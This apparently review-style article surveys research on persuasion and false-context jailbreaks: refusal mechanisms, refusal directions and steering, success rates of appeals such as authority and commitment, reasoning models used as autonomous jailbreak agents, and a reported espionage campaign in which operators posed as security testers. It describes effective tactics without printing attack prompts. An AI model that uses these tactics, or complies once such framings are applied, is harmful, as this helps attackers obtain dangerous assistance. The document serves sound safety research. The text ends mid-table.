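# Persuasion and false-context jailbreaks: do they change a language model's judgment of harm or override it?

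## Harm judgments, refusals and three ways a refusal can fail

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would refuse if the user simply asked. Many jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance by encoding it, but persuasion and false-context attacks state it openly. In a persuasion attack, the user gives the model reasons or social pressure to comply, such as an appeal to authority, evidence or sympathy. In a false-context attack, the user invents facts about themselves or the situation, such as a profession, a research purpose or an authorization.

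When such an attack works, the model may have been convinced that the request is benign, or it may still recognize the harm and help anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. A model that believes false claims needs to become harder to fool. If the model judges the harm correctly but helps anyway, a monitor that reads the judgment could in principle catch the attack. "Harm judgment" here means the model's assessment of how likely and how serious the harm from answering would be, as far as one can infer it from the model's words or internal states.

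### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about locks, poisons and fraud, and about what people think of burglars, poisoners and fraudsters. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

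OpenAI has changed what it rewards when training models to handle unsafe requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's older practice as teaching a model either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues found this brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded request for details about igniting a fireworks material, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. For GPT-5, the company switched to a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, while a refusal can still get some reward if it gives a reason and offers alternatives. As a side effect, newer models often give partial, high-level answers, which makes "refused or complied"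 a cruder measure than it was in 2023.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to weigh the probability and severity of harm against the benefits of helping. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

This training doesn't have to teach the model what harm is. A model can recognize that a request is dangerous without being disposed to refuse it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that see video from the user's point of view, tests the two abilities separately. It has a model name the intended action, who would be harmed, how, and with what consequences, without asking whether the model would comply. It scores refusals on their own because a refusal does not show whether the model understood the risk.

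The idea that the two abilities also arise at different stages of training goes back at least to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that safety training ties those concepts to refusal. The best current evidence comes from *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their post-trained versions. The researchers measured how well a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts using each model's internal numbers. They also measured how strongly each part of the network pushed the output toward refusing words and away from complying ones, and how much harder it pushed on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The separation was already clear in the base models, and post-training did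 not systematically improve it. The push toward refusal from the MLP blocks, which process each token's information separately, grew in all 18 pairs.

Refusal may also depend on only a small part of what the model has learned about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the OLMo model's moral judgments depend on several dimensions of an internal moral representation, while its refusals depend almost entirely on the one that tracks harm.

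Current base models can refuse harmful requests before any instruction training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three base models, and Qwen refused 97.5% of them, Llama 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. Pretraining data may now include safety examples. It is therefore too simple to say that models learn to recognize harm in pretraining and to refuse in post-training, though the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing doesn't depend on that account.

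### The 2023 hypothesis

If the steps are separate, the link between them can fail. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential paper that came before most of the internal measurements, proposed two failure modes to explain why. Under competing objectives, a prompt makes the model's safety training conflict with its training to continue text and follow instructions, and the latter prevails. Under mismatched generalization, the request arrives in a form that pretraining covered but safety training did not, such as an unusual encoding, so the model understands it but has never learned to refuse anything like it. Attacks based on these failure modes succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

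*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the competing-objectives account, classifying "for research" and "for educational purposes" framings under it. The account remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one and says the reasons safeguards fail are still insufficiently understood. The account also doesn't settle whether persuasion and false context change a model's judgment of harm or override it. A claimed research purpose might strengthen the pull toward helpfulness without changing the model's view of the danger. It might equally make the model think misuse is less likely, in which case the objectives would hardly compete.

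### A rule for telling the cases apart

Suppose someone asks a chat model how to open a common door lock without its key. Let q be the probability that the person will misuse the answer, H the harm if they do, and B the benefit if the person is legitimate. A simple decision rule is to help only if

qH < (1 − q)B,

that is, only if the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Count the benefit of an answer to one honest asker as 1, the harm of one misuse as 20, and put the chance of misuse at 10%. The expected harm is then 2 and the expected benefit 0.9, and the rule comes out for refusing.

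Anthropic similarly suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. With the numbers above, 100 are burglars who together do 2,000 units of harm, and 900 are honest people who together gain 900 units of benefit. The break-even point is q = B/(B + H), here 1/21 or a little under 5%. This formula also accounts for the constitution's remarks that some tasks deserve a refusal even if only one asker in a million is malicious (H is enormous), and that others are fine even if most askers mean harm (H is tiny, or B is large).

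Now let the same person add something to the question, and let the model help. There are three ways this can come about.

| Case | q | H | B | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10% | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | refuse | refuses |
| Revised recognition | 2% | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.98 | help | helps |
| Outweighing | 10% | 20 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | help | helps |
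| Refusal suppression | 10% | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | refuse | helps |

In revised recognition, the attack changes the harm judgment, so the model takes the request to be benign. The person claims to be a locksmith, the model believes it, and q drops to 2%. Helping is the right decision given that belief, so if the claim is false, the model's mistake is in believing it. An attack might also lower H by convincing the model that the method is in every library, so its answer would add little to what a burglar already has. If H fell from 20 to 5, the rule would favor helping even with q still at 10% (0.5 against 0.9). This is also revised recognition, because the harm judgment covers both seriousness and likelihood.

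In outweighing, the harm judgment stays the same, but a competing consideration becomes stronger. Suppose the person writes that an elderly neighbor is stuck behind the door without medicine. The model's estimate of the benefit of a legitimate answer rises to 3, while the chance of misuse and the expected harm of 2 stay the same. The competing consideration need not be a benefit in the ordinary sense, since pressure to please an insistent user could have the same effect.

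In refusal suppression, the model does not accept the locksmith story or judge that answering has any special benefit. By its own standards it should refuse, but it answers. Its recognition of harm fails to produce a refusal, without any weighing of reasons. Wei and colleagues use "refusal suppression" for a type of attack prompt that forbids the model the usual wording of a refusal. Here the term refers to what happens in the model, whatever the prompt. Outweighing and refusal suppression are both forms of override, meaning that the model complies although it still judges the request harmful.

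The model gives the same few paragraphs about locks in all three cases, so the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. Real appeals also mix the cases, since a model that believes the story about the neighbor will probably lower q as well as raise B. Raising the stakes can still help distinguish outweighing from a suppressed refusal. With q at 10% and B at 3, the benefit no longer outweighs the risk of harm once H passes 27, so a model that is weighing the two should refuse again when H is high enough. There is no such reason to expect a suppressed refusal to return.

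The rule is a tool for telling the cases apart and doesn't assume that a model stores three numbers and multiplies them. It is also an incomplete account of what developers want. Anthropic has Claude treat harm it causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else commits with its help. In the example from Anthropic's constitution, a locksmith who burgles a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. The constitution also lets unverified claims raise or lower the likelihood of a malicious reading, in effect changing q. And it sets hard constraints, such as never helping to create bioweapons, that are supposed to hold whatever the value of B. A model that followed such a constraint perfectly could not fail by outweighing there.

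### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Researchers look for the harm judgment itself in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in a running list of numbers. In a small model such as the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the list is 2,048 numbers long. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space and test whether different kinds of prompts produce points in different regions.

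Researchers usually answer this by finding a direction in the model's activations. They run the model on two classes of prompts, average the activations within each class at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other. In a made-up two-dimensional example, if harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. A new prompt's projection is how far it lies along this direction. A prompt at (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is closer to the harmful average's 3 than to the harmless average's 1. Its second coordinate doesn't affect the projection.

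A direction's meaning depends on which prompts went into the two averages. Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction, while contrasting prompts the model refused with prompts it accepted gives a refusal direction, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). In ordinary use, models refuse mostly harmful requests, so the two contrasts overlap heavily. The averages can also pick up unintended differences between the prompts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a plain difference of averages picked up the prompts' topics and how current their subject matter was. The refusals there came from a small model declining questions it could not answer, so the finding is a warning about the method more than a result about safety.

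A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. If a probe does well on prompts it has not seen, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a system that can skip some of its layers. A probe at layer 16 strongly marked a prompt as harmful, yet changing a single later choice, whether to run or skip one layer, could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. This happened for only six combinations of prompt and layer, while another 170 refusals held, so the result shows that such a change is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

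Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, used projections to ask a question close to the decision rule. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in plain conversation and with access to software tools. All eight refused less often with tools, and Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to under 10%. Harmfulness remained readable in both settings. For requests with equal projections onto the harmfulness direction, the models refused less in the tool setting, as if the threshold for refusing had risen. This looks like an override, but it doesn't distinguish outweighing from refusal suppression, since either would appear as a higher threshold. The comparison also assumes that equal projections mean equal perceived harm, although the harmfulness directions in the two settings only partly agree.

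Researchers can go beyond reading a direction by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model runs. They then observe how the model's behavior changes. In the toy example, adding (2, 0) to a harmless prompt at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), the harmful average. Erasing the direction sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If the edit changes behavior much more than random edits of the same size do, the direction has some causal role.

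Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, came close to changing q directly. They built a compact summary of what a model infers about its user and used probes to check that the inferences could be read from it. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B from "adversarial user" toward "benign user" without changing the wording of the harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%, so most survived the edit. Random edits of the same size and edits to the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects. Something that works like an estimate of the user's intent therefore feeds into refusal, and a lie about who is asking could reduce refusals by changing that estimate. However, in these models the direction for benign intent nearly coincides with the directions for a trusting, tolerant and friendly user, so the experiment shifted the model's whole impression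 of the person, not just its estimate of intent.

### The single refusal direction

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction. They tested the candidates on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best removed refusals when erased and best produced them when added, with little change to the model's other behavior.

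Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen direction on new requests. When they erased it at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. When they added it at a single layer, models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The direction "mediates" refusal in this sense. They presented the result as an existence proof, thought their method for finding the direction could be improved, and cautioned that the result might not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

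Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related non-compliance, including declining dangerous requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, but adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way. The reason refusal is so concentrated is less certain. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes it partly to repetitive training data, in which refusals keep opening with the same few words. Training with more varied openings made refusals harder to remove by erasing one direction, though the evidence comes from a single one-billion-parameter model.

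Arditi and colleagues computed the 2024 direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Because the models they used refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, the direction could reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both, which is its main limitation for the question of judgment and override. They also tested one jailbreak, a nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The string lowered the reading along the direction to about the level of harmless prompts. This suggests that the model no longer recognized the harm, but they noted that Zou and colleagues had earlier found a representation of harmfulness that such strings barely changed. Both findings can be true if harm and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025.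 A low reading on the 2024 direction would then be equally consistent with a model whose judgment of harm had changed and one whose judgment had been overridden.

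## What persuasion and false-context attacks consist of, and how often they work

Some of the reasons used in persuasion and false-context attacks bear directly on harm, such as a claim to be a locksmith, while others are irrelevant to it, such as a compliment, which doesn't make misuse any less likely. Sorting the attacks by reason gives a first idea of which part of a harm judgment each could change: the chance of misuse (q), the size of the harm (H) or the benefit of an honest answer (B).

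### The reasons attackers give

*SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads while working, but its distinctions are useful here too. It groups attacks that give the model a reason to comply into one family. Within that family, it separates claims of identity, professional standing and permission from claims of a scholarly or protective purpose, and it has other categories for sympathy, flattery and appeals to what others do. The table below matches such reasons to the terms of the decision rule that a careful listener would change if they believed the claim.

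| Reason offered | Term it bears on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed profession | q, sometimes B | Professionals rarely misuse such answers and may have more use for them |
| Research, teaching or protective purpose | q and B | Misuse is less likely, and the work may prevent harm |
| Consent of the owner or affected person | q | The same act stops being misuse |
| Permission from the developer or an administrator | none directly | Someone else has supposedly made the decision |
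| Evidence or argument | any | It depends on the content; free availability elsewhere, for example, lowers H |
| Endorsement by an expert or institution | q or H, indirectly | A credible person has presumably considered the risk |
| Sympathy | B, sometimes q | The need is greater, and people in distress seem less likely to be malicious |
| What other people or models do | H at most | An answer available elsewhere adds little harm |
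| Urgency or scarcity | B at most | Help may be worth more now than later |
| Flattery, returned favors, earlier commitments, threats | none | They concern the relationship with the user |

Invented authorization appears twice because it covers two different claims. One is that the owner of a computer system has agreed to a security test, which, if true, makes probing the system legitimate. The other is that the developer has lifted a restriction, which provides no new information about the risk but gives the model a reason to leave the decision to someone else.

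A model may not respond as a careful listener would. Holmov and colleagues found that the internal directions for a well-meaning user and a friendly user are nearly the same, so flattery might lower a model's estimate of q even though it is no evidence about intent. A stated research purpose might work without lowering that estimate, because requests worded that way usually get answers. The kind of reason used in an attack is therefore only a clue to how the attack works.

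### The founding study

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing into 13 strategies. The techniques include evidence, expert endorsement, flattery, threats and misrepresentation. Misrepresentation includes false claims about who is asking, so the taxonomy covers false context as well as persuasion.

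The researchers first tried all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5, using 42 harmful requests from 14 risk categories and rewording each request 20 times with each technique. The model blocked the plain requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did poorly. How well a technique worked depended heavily on the subject. Logical appeal worked well on requests involving the unauthorized practice of law but less well on political campaigning, and the opposite was true of appeals to negative emotion.

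GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored a 5. An answer that gave some harmful help without much detail counted as a refusal.

The headline rates come from a second experiment with 50 requests. In each trial, the attacker went through the 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, until one worked, and each request got up to 10 trials. Success reached 92% on Llama 2 and GPT-4 and 94% on GPT-3.5. But 10 trials allow up to 400 attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of working, about 91% of requests would succeed at least once. Judging by the first experiment, the real chance per attempt was probably much higher, but the headline rates don't measure it. Rewording the prompts before they reached the models lowered the rates, though more than half of the requests still succeeded against the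 two GPT models.

Zeng and colleagues also suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade, because attacks on GPT-4 succeeded in fewer trials than attacks on GPT-3.5. After three trials, attacks had succeeded for 88% of requests to GPT-4 and 86% of requests to GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50. The difference between these models and Anthropic's was far larger, since no attack succeeded against Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three trials. All of these models are now obsolete, but large differences between developers have persisted.

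### Which appeals move which models

Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, tested whether different kinds of persuasion work on different models. They used seven principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, reciprocity, commitment, social proof (following what others do), liking, scarcity and unity (shared identity). They had a model without safety training reword 520 harmful requests once for each principle, then gave the rewordings to six openly available models. They counted a request as a success if any of its seven rewordings worked, and compared the success rate with that of a single attempt at the plain request.

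That comparison favors persuasion, because persuasion gets seven tries and the plain request gets one. As a rough correction, the last column of this table gives the probability that at least one of seven independent plain tries succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁷ if a single try succeeds with probability p. Some requests are harder than others, which would make the true figure lower, so the column is an upper limit.

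| Model | Plain request, one try | Any of seven persuasive rewordings | Seven plain tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

For Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, persuasion worked much more often than repetition alone could have. For the other three models, the extra tries might account for much of the rise, but we can't tell how much from this design.

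The ranking of principles, based on how much harmful information the answers contained, differed between models. Scarcity came first for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, authority for Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and unity for DeepSeek-R1. Authority came last for Llama 3. Every model received the same rewordings, so uneven rewording quality can't easily explain these differences.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested the same seven principles with a better comparison, pairing each prompt that used a principle with a control that didn't. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, using a principle raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In half of the test, the user asked the model to insult them. That request involves very little harm, so the result is better evidence about social pressure than about harm judgments. The other request, for instructions to synthesize a restricted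 substance, is more relevant to harm judgments.

The researchers now call that study preliminary. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) kept only the synthesis requests, covering six regulated substances, and tested three models that reason before answering: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, principle, prompt version and substance, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

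| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The 35.3% compliance rate is not typical, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that compliance could either rise or fall.

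How much a principle raised compliance didn't follow its relevance to harm. Commitment, meaning that the model had already answered a milder request, has no bearing on q, H or B, yet it had the largest effect. Authority, which should bear on q, had a modest effect. If models simply updated on evidence about the asker, we would expect authority to have more effect than commitment. But in the published example for commitment, the control is the bare request with no earlier exchange, so the rise may partly reflect having related chemistry already in the conversation. The researchers also warn that effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle, so the table shouldn't serve as a general ranking.

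Compliance with the controls, which contained no persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same throughout. The rate was highest for the social proof control, which already presented the synthesis as ordinary university material. So the setting of a request made more difference than most of the appeals did, which suggests that false context may matter at least as much as persuasion in the narrow sense.

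Other rankings differ from this one. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested open models in several Indian languages, found authority endorsement, misrepresentation and logical appeal much more effective than strategies such as exploiting confirmation bias. This is close to the 2024 pattern. The paper also found that attacks had lower success rates in some languages, often because the models handled the language poorly rather than because they were safer.

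### Models as persuaders

Attackers can now have a model do the persuading for them. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests in 10-turn conversations. Three models, two of which were also among the targets, graded the answers from 0 to 5, and again only the top grade counted as success.

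The headline rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-graded answer in at least one pairing of attacker and target. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave such answers to 2.86% of the requests, o4-mini to 34.29%, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, none gave such answers to more than 4.28% of them. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%, largely because Qwen3 tended to disclose its tactics to the target.

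Hagendorff and colleagues also counted the tactics attackers used. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of cases, educational or research framing in 68.56%, and hypothetical framing in 65.67%. The tactics largely matched those suggested in the attackers' instructions. These figures measure how often attackers used each tactic across their messages, including messages that failed, so they don't show which tactics caused success. If flattery appeared in 85 of 100 successful conversations and 85 of 100 failed ones, for example, the success rate would be 50% with or without it. Testing whether a tactic causes success requires an experiment that changes only that tactic, as Meincke and colleagues try to do with matched controls.

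Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, applied the same idea to newer models and a different kind of harm. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.20 each tried to persuade the other two and a copy of itself to write essays against an established consensus, such as essays denying human-caused climate change. Each pairing had ten five-turn conversations on each of six topics, and a conversation counted as a success if it produced an essay at any point. The average success rate ranged from 0% for Grok against itself to 65% for Opus against itself.

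The topic mattered as much as the pairing. Opus wrote a creationist essay in all 30 of its conversations on that topic, while only one of the 90 conversations about the Holocaust produced a denial essay. Some of the zero rates come from attackers that declined to argue the case. The attackers could also use a fictional framing that their instructions suggested, so the rates do not measure the effect of argument alone. The stronger attackers came up with their own arguments, including that other AI systems help with such requests and that refusing keeps readers from evaluating a view.

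### How often the attacks work on models from 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest independent test of recent models that separates persuasion from other attacks. It tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. In the persuasion test, an attacker model reframed each request in a single message, without feedback from the target. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, agreed.

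Persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of the requests with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fable 5 often returned no answer, but the models ranked in the same order when unanswered prompts were left out (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). The tests on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model, so Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, fixed disguises such as encodings worked in less than 0.2% of attempts. An adaptive attack that searches through many versions of a prompt succeeded more often than persuasion on all three models, though only by about a percentage point on Fable 5.1.

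Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of persuasion and adaptive search attempts combined worked. Franco connects the model's weak areas with plausible professional framings, such as a researcher studying coercion. This would fit a model that gives claimed purposes a lot of weight, but Franco didn't vary the framings one by one.

Attacks can succeed more often when the attacker feigns harmless intent over several turns. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), the direct success rate of such attacks was 34% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% on GPT-5, where an earlier multi-turn method had never succeeded. *ADVERSA* (2026) found that an academic framing worked in the first round against both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tested only five conversations per model, so this result shows only that such framings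 can still work.

Developers' own reports are less specific about persuasion. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) covering Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5. The first finding is consistent with Franco's if Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do.

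An attack's success rate against a model also differs from its rate against the product people use, which may have extra safeguards. Safety instructions on Anthropic's claude.ai site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that separate classifiers monitor conversations with Fable 5 for dangerous cybersecurity tasks. They block ambiguous requests even when the purpose might be defensive, so claiming a profession should help an attacker less there than against the model alone. Anthropic still thinks that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

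### A case outside the laboratory

Attackers have used false context in a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

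The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the intrusions as defensive testing. They combined a claimed profession with invented authorization. Security professionals do the same scanning and probing with the owner's consent, so authorization is what distinguishes their work from an attack. In its full report, Anthropic called role-play the key to the operation and wrote that the operators had "convinced" Claude.

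Taken literally, that describes a change in whether Claude recognized the harm. But the operators also split the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and hid the wider purpose from the model. Claude may have believed the story, or it may have had too little information on most tasks to suspect anything. If it lacked information, it could have judged each task reasonably even if the false story had little effect. Anthropic's account doesn't distinguish between these explanations or measure what the model recognized while it worked. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, which shows that someone looking at the whole campaign could see the pattern.

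### What success rates leave out

All these rates measure compliance. A grader decides whether each answer contains harmful help, regardless of why the model gave it. Franco's test produced 235 persuasion successes against Opus 4.8, a rate of 3.00%. That rate would be the same whether every successful attack changed the model's judgment of harm or every one overrode it.

Some of the answers contain hints that the model still saw a problem with the request. Franco read a random sample of the attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had agreed were successful. In about a fifth, the model opened with a refusal or with defensive or educational framing, then supplied the substance anyway. In one, it called the request emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognize. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, Opus 4.7 repeatedly wrote forceful climate-denial essays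 but kept a note identifying them as one-sided, even after several requests to remove it.

When a model complies but includes a warning, the answer is weak evidence that the attack overrode its judgment of harm rather than changed it, because the model could still state the problem. But the warning may only be a habit of phrasing from training, and a model that presents manipulation tactics as things to recognize may have come to judge the answer protective. An answer without a warning is no better as evidence, since a model can recognize harm without mentioning it.

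The experiments by Meincke and colleagues give good evidence that persuasion changes what models do, but they don't show whether it changes a model's judgment of harm or overrides it. Better controls would not settle this, because researchers would need to measure the harm judgment separately in the same conversations in which the model complies.

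## The case that the request comes to look benign

Researchers have taken such measurements inside open models, and some interpret the results as evidence that these jailbreaks change whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. On this view, the model would still refuse if it recognized the harm.

If a jailbreak makes a model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, the model's answer needs no further explanation, because chat models routinely answer harmless requests. This view would also explain how very different-looking attacks can all work, if each lowers the same internal signal of harm.

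### The harmfulness signal during an attack

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for such a shared signal. Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that harmfulness stays readable during a jailbreak came from only two kinds of jailbreak and one early open model, Vicuna. Ball and colleagues collected 26 kinds and 352 harmful prompts. The kinds include role-play characters without ethics, rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal, odd formatting demands, harmful questions placed among harmless writing tasks, and nonsense strings.

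Ball and colleagues used seven open chat models. Many of the jailbreaks worked on Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B and two sizes of Vicuna. Most failed on the three Llama models, so they tested those with only the two or three attacks that worked.

For each kind of jailbreak, they computed a jailbreak vector. They ran the model on a harmful request alone and on the same request inside the jailbreak, recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and subtracted the first set from the second. They then averaged the differences over 282 such pairs to get the shift that this kind of jailbreak produces regardless of the request.

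The harmfulness vector is the usual difference between the averages for harmful and harmless questions. ChatGPT wrote the harmless questions by changing each harmful one while keeping most of its words, which limits unrelated differences in topic or phrasing. When Ball and colleagues added the vector to harmless questions, the models began to refuse them. Vicuna 13B, for example, refused a question about where gardeners meet online.

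Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the four susceptible models, the jailbreak vectors had average cosine similarities to one another of 0.49 to 0.66. On all of these models except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors also pointed away from the harmfulness vector.

Ball and colleagues also tracked similarity to the harmfulness vector token by token. It rose steeply toward the end of the instruction when the request was plainly harmful, but was lower at that point in successful jailbreaks, to varying degrees. They concluded that effective jailbreaks "noticeably reduce a model's perception of prompt harmfulness".

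A lower cosine similarity would not by itself prove that the harmfulness signal shrank. If harmfulness is the first coordinate, an activation of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 to it. A long jailbreak that added five units of unrelated content would give (3, 6) and lower the similarity to 0.45, with the harmfulness component still at 3. In the two Vicuna models and Qwen, however, the jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so the component itself must have fallen on average.

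### Removing the shift

To test whether the shift causes compliance, Ball and colleagues took up to 20 successful attacks of each kind and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token while the model ran. On Vicuna 13B, average success fell from 100% to about 2%. Vectors from one kind of jailbreak also stopped other kinds; for instance, a vector from nonsense strings stopped role-play attacks. A random vector of the same length left 66% of the attacks working, and some of its effect came from garbling the answers.

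They then removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the test. Suppose a jailbreak vector is (−3, 2), with harmfulness again as the first coordinate. Subtracting it adds 3 units of harmfulness and removes 2 units of some other feature. Without its harmfulness component, the vector is (0, 2), and subtracting it changes only that other feature. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting these reduced vectors left about 48% of the attacks working.

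The last column of the table shows what percentage of their advantage over a random vector the jailbreak vectors lost when the harmfulness component was removed. On Vicuna 13B, the advantage fell from 64 percentage points to 18, a loss of 72%.

| Model | Success after subtracting a random vector | After jailbreak vectors | After jailbreak vectors without harmfulness | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
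| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% | 72% |
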